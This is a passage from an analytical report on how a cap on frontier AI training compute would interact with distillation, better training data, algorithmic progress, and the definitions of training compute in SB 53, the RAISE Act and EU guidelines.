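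If the agencies are right, a cap in the United States alone would also slow the Chinese companies somewhat, because the American models they learn from would improve more slowly. They could still train larger models themselves if they had the chips. American companies might then want to learn from Chinese models, which would be easy with open-weight models because anyone can download them and read their output probabilities. Companies in each country already seem to build on models from the other. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's outputs, and Cursor, an American company, built its coding model on K2's successor.

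Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. But Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, and the model's developer can do little to prevent this.

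## Better training data

A developer can also improve the training data that doesn't come from a teacher model. Training on a token takes the same compute whether it comes from a physics textbook or a page of spam, so replacing the spam with more useful data gives a better model for the same training compute.

### Filtering the web

Most pretraining data starts as a crawl of the public web. Developers extract the readable text, remove duplicates, discard bad pages and decide how much code, mathematics and other specialized material to add. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested these steps one at a time, using a fixed training recipe and a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text. The table shows results for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 29 billion training tokens. Each score is an average over 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

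| Change to the data | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Extract text from web pages with a better tool | 20.7 | 24.5 |
| Keep only the pages that a classifier rates highly | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Add Wikipedia, books, code and papers to C4, an older web dataset | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| Add the same sources to the best filtered web data | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The best classifier was a very simple one that looks at single words and pairs of words. It beat a language model that judged whether each page was useful. The examples of good text used to train the classifier mattered a lot. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens scored 41.0 when the classifier was trained to favor clear answers to questions, but 35.7 when it was trained to favor Wikipedia.

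Removing duplicates helps because repeated passages waste compute and make the model more likely to memorize them. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that repeating a moderately sized part of the data many times does the most damage. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* uses a fitted formula to calculate good proportions for mixing data sources, which developers have usually chosen by trial and error.

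Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, close to the 66 percent of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute. Better data explains only part of that difference, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, much further past the compute-optimal amount for its size. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, this extra overtraining accounts for a factor of about 2.5, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for the data. Li and colleagues' model was also weaker than Llama 3 8B at code and math.

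A cleaner comparison used the same 7-billion-parameter model and changed only the data. The model scored 44.1 when trained on 140 billion tokens of the new dataset and 41.9 when trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered dataset. At that scale, the better filter more than made up for using half the compute.

The gain from filtering may be smaller at the frontier, because a strict filter leaves less text and a large run has to repeat it more often. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share of pages to keep rises with compute, in proportion to C^0.14 for one pool of web text and C^0.25 for another. At 10^23 FLOP, the formulas give an optimum of the top 10 percent of the first pool and the top 30 percent of the second. If the same trends continued to 10^26 FLOP, a developer should keep about a quarter of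 the first pool and all of the second.

A capped developer can filter its pages more strictly than an uncapped one. In year 5 of the running example, when the gap in compute is 32-fold, under these formulas the uncapped developer would keep 1.6 to 2.4 times as large a share of the pages as the capped one. The capped developer's data would be better on average, which would make up for a little of the gap in compute.

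### More passes over the same text

The stock of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, far more slowly than training compute. Developers can train on the same text several times to make up for this. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that up to four passes over the data were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Their formula for the value of repeated data includes a constant, R*, which is about 15.4 according to lecture slides by Lyu (2026). With that value, four passes over a dataset are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text.

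A cap eases this shortage. Suppose both developers in the running example have 40 trillion tokens in year 0, the stock grows 3 percent a year, and each trains on 20 tokens per parameter. By year 5, the capped developer needs about 2.2 passes over its data, and by the formula that data is worth 98 percent as much as new text. The uncapped developer needs almost 13 passes, and its data is worth only 73 percent as much as new text. The uncapped developer reaches four passes in year 4, and the capped one in year 7. Both would get there sooner if they overtrained.

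The formula is probably too optimistic about large numbers of passes, because it assumes that repetition never does harm. With enough repetition, a model overfits, meaning it learns the quirks of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, 2026) finds that the safe number of passes grows with the size of the dataset, which should help frontier developers. The theory behind that result covers a much simpler kind of model, though Yan and colleagues also ran some tests on language models.

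### Training with almost unlimited compute

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studies how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text, only 200 million tokens, if compute is unlimited. With standard methods, training for more passes over the text eventually made the models worse, and so did adding parameters.

Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step and so weakens patterns with little support in the data. The best setting for large models was over 30 times the usual one. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* also finds that strong weight decay reduces overfitting, by about 70 percent on the paper's measure.

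The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Models that start from different random parameters or see the data in a different order learn somewhat different features of the text, so their averaged predictions are better than those of any one model.

| Method | Estimated best loss | Value of the data compared with the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 1 |
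| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3 |
| Stronger weight decay and many models | 3.17 | 5.2 |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and the last row also assumes infinitely many of them. The best combination that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had the same effect as training on 3.75 times as much data. Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but they distilled eight small models into one and kept 83 percent of the improvement.

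A developer under a compute cap would waste compute by using this method on ordinary web text. Training the five models took roughly 10^20 FLOP and made 200 million tokens as useful as 750 million. With the same compute and enough text, a developer could train one model of about 900 million parameters on 18 billion new tokens. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats plentiful data as a separate case, in which compute is the constraint and the usual Chinchilla calculation applies.

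These methods could still be useful for specialized text, which remains scarce under a cap. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token set of math text. Using smaller batches, repeating passes over the data and combining eight models raised the average score on three math tests from 30.6 to 40.6 percent. Ordinary training on the full set gave 39.2 percent.

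### Rewritten text

A model can also rewrite existing text. It might turn a rambling forum thread into a clear explanation, or a textbook chapter into questions and answers. Training a new model on the same facts in several forms should teach it more than repeating identical text.

Kim and colleagues found that a model can generate useful training text even for another model of the same size. They trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it generate text without any prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the real text alone. By keeping the real text in the mixture, they avoided the decline that often follows when models learn from their own output.

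Frontier developers use synthetic text widely, but there is little public evidence of how much it helps them. Patel and Han left synthetic text out of their experiments, and they list as an open question whether using it to expand a small, high-quality dataset works better than repeating the dataset.

### Paying for examples and tasks

Little text on the web shows, step by step, how a doctor reaches a diagnosis or an accountant closes the books. Developers pay experts to write such examples, along with questions and answers for reinforcement learning. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) put the yearly revenue of the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI at about $1 billion each, mostly from large AI companies.

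Developers also buy environments for RL. An environment gives the model a task, tools and a place to work, such as a copy of a shopping website or a computer with files on it. It then checks the result. Because the model can attempt each task many times, one environment can generate far more training data than one written example. But the developer has to keep buying harder environments as the model improves.

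Expert data is expensive, but training on it takes very little compute. Suppose an expert's example costs $100 and contains 1,000 tokens. A billion dollars would buy 10 million examples, or 10 billion tokens. Training the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model on all of them would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.03 percent of the year-0 limit. A company that can't spend its money on a larger training run could spend more of it on expert data, though it may run short of experts who can still teach the model something.

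### The compute used to prepare data

Preparing data also takes compute. Some of the filters that Li and colleagues tested use a 154-million-parameter model to score every page. Scoring the whole 240-trillion-token pool this way would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the year-0 limit. The simple classifier that performed best takes far less compute.

Rewriting can take much more compute. If the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model reads 10 trillion tokens and generates another 10 trillion, it uses about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. A 10-billion-parameter model would use a fiftieth as much compute, but might produce worse text.

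Developers also have to train models to find out which data is best, but these models can be small. Li and colleagues found that scores from 1.4-billion-parameter models, which took about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP each, closely tracked the scores of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on the same datasets. A cap on the largest training run would not restrict these experiments. However, their results can be misleading because the best data filter changes with scale.

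### Is most progress really data progress?

Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's much older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge credits larger datasets that closely match the tasks people care about, but admits to having no detailed evidence. Millidge proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

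Patel and Han ran essentially this test and found a larger gain from data (12.0-fold) than from model recipes (3.7-fold). When they changed both together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. That is well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give, although they describe the two effects as mostly independent. The separate figures therefore can't be multiplied together, and one or both may be too high for a developer that has already made the other improvement.

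The experiment may also understate the value of model design. Many design improvements make very large runs stable or practical, which doesn't help a small run. Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while a large model can learn from a lot of mediocre text.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It attributes most of the measured efficiency gains to two changes in model design and training that matter more at larger scale, and leaves data mostly to future work. But its experiments measure how well models predict a fixed body of text. Data that resembles a math exam can greatly improve exam scores without making a model much better at predicting web pages. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, has said that the paper neither claims that data must explain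 the remaining gains nor tries to explain improvements in capability more broadly.

How much better data contributes depends partly on what one counts as progress. Steven Byrnes makes a similar distinction in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, using the example of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2's performance for about $73, a six-hundredth of the original training cost. Byrnes guesses that better data cut the cost 8-fold, better learning algorithms cut it 5-fold, and cheaper hardware and faster software account for the rest. Byrnes chose these numbers to fit the total, but they show that a large data effect on benchmarks is compatible with a modest one on loss.

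In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. Ho adds that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than methods that need scale. RL and longer reasoning could also explain these gains, and RL depends on good tasks, so dividing the credit is somewhat arbitrary.

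For a developer under a cap, it matters more whether data can keep improving. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are different selections from the same web crawl, and a developer can select the best pages only once. Gains from filtering alone will probably run out well before a long-lasting cap ends. Developers can keep adding to the supply with purchased examples, new environments and rewritten text, and the rewritten text should get better as the models that write it improve. Millidge is skeptical about purchased examples and new environments, arguing that covering every human skill by hand would be slow and extremely expensive. Patel and Han cite a more optimistic point from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that much past progress in data came from the kind of trial and error that AI researchers could automate.

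Uncapped developers would make many of these improvements too. Better data therefore narrows the gap between capped and uncapped developers only to the extent that a cap leads developers to spend more on data, or lets them train on scarce, high-quality text that a larger run would exhaust.

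## More efficient algorithms, and whether a cap slows them

Better algorithms, like better data, raise capability by getting more out of each FLOP. They include new model designs, better ways to adjust the parameters, and better ways to divide compute between parameters and data. If a new method needs a third as much training compute as an old one to reach the same performance, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. A run of 10^26 FLOP with the new method then has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because the old method would need that much to match it.

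If efficiency triples every year regardless of the cap, the developer in the running example gains more from better algorithms than from the yearly doubling of its compute limit. But a cap could also slow algorithmic progress, because developers need compute to find better algorithms and some algorithms help much more in large runs than in small ones.

### From threefold to sixtyfold

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. As *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes it, the training compute needed for a given performance fell 2.83-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, or about 22,000-fold in total.

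Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, with the method behind the ECI, and assumed that a model's position on it follows

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

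The result depends heavily on k, because if compute contributes less to capability, algorithms must account for more of the observed progress. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold gains a year, and the third gives twentyfold. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

The highest estimates measure how fast developers catch up with a level already reached. On an index that averages ten benchmarks, the smallest training run that reached a given score shrank by a median of 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold. Rates for individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so neither figure is precise.

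Matching an existing model's capability is easier than advancing the frontier. The first model to reach a given capability may have used far more training compute than necessary, and later developers can distill from it. Some later models also reason at length, which substitutes inference compute for training compute. The catch-up rate helps estimate when a company far below the cap could match today's best models. If the training compute needed falls 16-fold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP a year later.

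For a developer at the cap, the frontier rate matters more. A sixfold yearly gain is worth 2.6 doublings of compute. If that gain continued unchanged, the cap in the running example would cut total growth from 4.6 doublings a year to 3.6, or by 22 percent. With a threefold gain, the cut would be 28 percent. Ho and colleagues estimate that even with training compute frozen, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the actual pace of 0.55. Whether the gain is threefold or sixfold changes the result only a little, and it matters much more whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under a cap.

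### A sharp fall in loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed using loss as a basis for shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase.

The figures are log-perplexities. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that a log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from 40 to 47 percent between the two models.

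Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold acceleration for METR by fitting two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4o, a loss reduction of 0.028, would take 15 months at the first rate and about two months at the second.

The acceleration may not come mainly from better algorithms. OpenAI plotted loss against time, but Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP, since larger runs and better data would also lower the curve. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If so, much of the steep fall is OpenAI catching up to where it would otherwise have been. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 2026 model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average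 of 0.04 or 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and far below the recent one.

The curve could also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Because the set contains only one company's code, a change in training data that happened to help with similar code could look like general progress.

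Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens are longer and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the switch could have hidden some of the earlier progress. It wouldn't explain the steep fall since February unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

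Anthropic's data make a pure artifact less likely. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability measure.

A faster fall in loss doesn't have to mean an equally sudden rise in capability, though. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the ECI did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

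### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train because of rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The disclosure doesn't include comparable figures for earlier Claude models, so we can't tell from it how fast efficiency has improved. Vladimir Nesov, who is outside Anthropic, guesses in a reply to backslashN that methods new in 2026 roughly tripled the effective compute of pretraining. If that is right, and if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as he also guesses, Anthropic could now train a model of the same quality with about 10^26.

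The figure also covers only the training of each released model, not the experiments that led to its training methods or the training of any larger teacher model. Anthropic might not have found the same methods with less research compute.

### Methods that work best in large runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the main reason to expect a cap to slow algorithmic progress. In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer and later refinements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8, compared with the 22 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total stayed below 100, far short of the 22,000 in the 2024 estimate.

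Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. To reach a lower loss, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, they estimated that the switch to Transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data improved it by another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88 percent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

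Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new algorithms. Steven Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that if researchers had adopted Transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger ones, the usual method would still have shown algorithmic progress every year. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but gains nothing relative to ordinary Transformers after the initial twofold improvement. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year.

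A capped developer would still benefit from the Transformer. The 32-fold gap in year 5 of the running example is between two developers that both use it, so the gap would be wider only if new algorithms also favored large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses the made-up example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. If the method's benefit kept growing with compute at the same rate, the uncapped developer would gain about 1.5 times as much from it in year 5, and the effective gap would widen from 32-fold to 47-fold.

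Davidson thinks this problem only slightly inflates AI companies' own estimates of algorithmic progress, because they probably measure it every few months and their training runs don't grow much in between. In another made-up example, a company that triples its training compute in a year measures an efficiency gain of about 3-fold, but would have measured 2.5-fold at the old scale. A developer whose runs had stopped growing would then still get most of the gain.

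Good methods can also be harder to find when their benefits depend on scale, because a method that would help a lot in a huge run may look useless in a small test. Even if developers found such methods, they might be unable to use them fully until the cap rose.

### The compute that research needs

Many past discoveries took little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to test, mostly because they were more efficient ways to do the same calculations, although some of these needed many chips. If a law had limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips, researchers could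 still have developed about half of the innovations.

The compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none. Barnett projects that the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, a hundredth of the year-0 limit in the running example. If year 0 were 2028 and the median and the cap kept growing at their respective rates, the median project would take about 20 years to reach the cap.

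These figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later testing at larger scale, and the unpublished work of closed developers. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, although Gundlach and colleagues found that a few changes produced most of the gains. But even a scale-dependent discovery can fit under the cap. Chinchilla, for example, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the total amount of research compute instead of the size of each project. They assume that algorithmic efficiency A grows according to

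dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

They also assume that capability depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute. They measure capability by the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes at a given success rate. If training and experimental compute grow in proportion, halving their growth rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

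Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years. The lengths of these delays are more useful than the dates, which come from the trend between 2019 and 2025.

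The model's central assumption is untested. Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, but they would also have done so if growth in the number of researchers drove algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizons rose steadily with training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. This supports the link from training compute to capability, but not the link from experiments to better algorithms.

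The main version of the model also leaves out research labor, so it rules out a large speed-up from AI systems doing the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that additional labor has already roughly doubled the speed of research without hitting a compute bottleneck. Davidson still considers it plausible that a bottleneck will appear later, or that progress would be much slower if training runs couldn't grow.

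### Capping the largest run, or experiments too

The table applies Whitfill and colleagues' equations to both kinds of cap. It uses the running example and a hypothetical λ/β of 1, which roughly fits their estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. Without a cap, compute for experiments grows fourfold a year, as training compute does.

| What the law limits | Yearly doublings from training compute | Yearly doublings from algorithms | Total | Speed compared with no cap |
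|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| Largest run may double each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 75% |
| Largest run and total experiments may both double | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Largest run may double, total experiments may not grow | 1 | falls toward 0 | falls toward 1 | falls toward 25% |

If the law limits only the largest run, algorithmic research can continue at full speed. It could even speed up, because the developer can run experiments on the chips it would have needed for larger runs. Suppose final training runs and experiments each take half of the compute at first, and total compute keeps growing fourfold a year. By year 5, experiments would get nearly twice as much compute as they would have without the cap. In this model, that would eventually double algorithmic efficiency and cut the 32-fold gap to about 16-fold. The boost can't grow beyond that, and it would be smaller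 if final runs started with less than half of the compute.

Scale-dependence reduces the developer's algorithmic gains under a cap, but it would have to be strong to cancel most of them. The limit in the example still doubles each year, and developers can test new methods in runs of up to 10^26 FLOP from the start. So a cap on the largest run alone would probably leave most algorithmic progress intact.

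If the law also limits experiments, its effect depends on whether it restricts the compute for each experiment or for all experiments combined. Barnett's data suggest that even a strict limit on each project would leave room for many discoveries. But researchers try many ideas that fail, and a limit on total compute would let them try fewer. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a limit on total experimental compute that doubles each year would halve the rate of algorithmic progress.

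More research labor could make up for part of that. In an extension of the model, Whitfill and colleagues let labor and experimental compute together produce new ideas. If the two matter equally and labor grows fourfold a year while experimental compute doubles, algorithms contribute 1.5 doublings a year instead of 1. The total is then 2.5 doublings a year, or 63 percent of the uncapped rate. Human research staff could hardly grow that fast for long, but the number of AI systems doing research might. Barnett also expects researchers who are short of compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that take less compute to develop.

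## What counts as training compute, and what each definition misses

A cap on the largest training run needs a rule for which FLOP count toward that run. Besides training the final model, developers use compute to generate training data, train teacher models and run experiments. Laws and proposals differ on how much of this compute to count.

The following table is hypothetical. In year 2 of the running example, the cap allows 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer plans a model that uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for RL. The table adds the project's other uses of compute one at a time, from the narrowest definition of training compute to the widest.

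| Use of compute | Amount (10^26 FLOP) | Running total | Definition that counts this much | First year the cap allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 | 2 | Pretraining only | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 2 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1 | 5 | The EU's cumulative count | 3 |
| Training the teacher model | 3 | 8 | A count that adds teachers | 3 |
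| Experiments | 5 | 13 | All computation that led to the model | 4 |

The project uses half of the limit under the narrowest definition and more than three times the limit under the widest. Depending on the definition, the developer could train the model in year 1 or would have to wait until year 4. None of the totals includes the compute for answering users' questions.

### Pretraining alone, or post-training too

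Heim and Koessler recommended the narrowest definition in 2024, when fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to pretraining compute. In the ledger, that definition leaves out half of the final model's training compute. The developer could increase RL compute tenfold without getting closer to the limit.

Pistillo and Villalobos point out that Executive Order 14110 didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. They suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because at about that level it had improved models' performance by roughly 2 percent, a small but statistically significant amount.

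State laws have since specified what counts as training compute. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) counts the original training run, fine-tuning, RL and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". California's definition is the same. Both laws use the figure as a threshold for safety and transparency duties, and neither limits the size of a training run.

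Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold even with RL counted, and many used considerably less, according to the passage that backslashN quotes. Anthropic would still be a "frontier developer" under New York's law if it had trained even one larger model. But a law based on this count alone would not cover some of the models that set performance records this year.

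New York's definition also leaves open how to measure RL compute. If a developer trains on every rollout, generating the rollouts takes about a quarter of the FLOP, so excluding generation would reduce the ledger's RL figure from 2 to 1.5. The exclusion would matter far more in other systems. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in self-play and only 10^11 to train on it, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A count without self-play would therefore miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

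### The European count

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubted that this wording would capture the source of reasoning models' capabilities unless regulators stretched it quite far.

A few months later, the European Commission did broaden it. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

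Under the guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data it discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

Counting the compute used to generate discarded tokens makes a large difference to the total. With 10^26 FLOP, the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model can generate 100 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps one token in ten, counting only the kept tokens would reduce the recorded generation compute to 10^25 FLOP. Training on them would take another 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is already counted under pretraining.

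Generating synthetic data can take a substantial share of a project's compute. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), by Epoch AI with contributors from Google DeepMind, estimates that synthetic data generation took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case.

Erben and colleagues would exclude most synthetic data generation from training compute. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Self-play counts because the games are most useful to the version of the model that played them. Generating a set of written answers usually doesn't count, because the developer can store the answers and use them to train other models. They compare generating such data to building an ordinary dataset,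 but acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

The Commission's rule is better for a growth cap. In the earlier example of Ord's loop, where a new model trains on answers that an old one worked out at length, a cap that left out the compute used to generate reusable data would count only about a three-hundredth of the total.

The guidelines, however, were written for a threshold and are too loose for a cap that doubles each year. Developers may use any estimate they judge accurate to within 30 percent, so they could report 4 × 10^26 FLOP when the true figure was anywhere between 2.8 and 5.2 × 10^26. That range includes both the state-law total and the European total in the ledger. In the running example, an extra 30 percent equals more than four months of permitted growth.

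The total also depends on whether a developer counts operations from the model's size and data or estimates them from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, or about half a year of growth. They recommend requiring both estimates and using their geometric mean. They would also let developers leave out minor operations that together use less than 20 percent of training compute. That allowance makes sense for a threshold meant to distinguish models of very different sizes, but it is large for a cap.

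### Models that other companies modify

Many companies build on a model that someone else trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes these cases as exceptional. A company above that threshold has documentation duties only for its modification. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, so the company also takes on the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

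This rule applies only to other companies. When a developer continues training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old.

If the ledger's model has a European total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, another company could use up to about 1.7 × 10^26 to modify it without becoming responsible for the result. That is more than the whole limit in year 0. California's SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold, covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. Unlike a fraction, which allows larger modifications every year, a fixed threshold becomes stricter relative to the original model as models grow.

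Cursor's Composer 2.5 would be well over the one-third threshold. If the outside estimate is right that 85 percent of the model's compute was Cursor's own post-training, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot used for the original model.

The one-third rule determines who has legal duties, but it would be a poor exemption from a cap because a developer could train a model already at the limit with another third as much compute, and none of it would count. New York's wording appears to avoid this by adding the compute used for modifications to that of the original run, regardless of who did the original run.

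### Teachers and old weights

The ledger's teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Neither the state laws nor the Commission's guidelines count this toward the student's total. The guidelines say explicitly that developers needn't count the compute used to train a parent model used in distillation, even if the parent is an earlier form of the same model.

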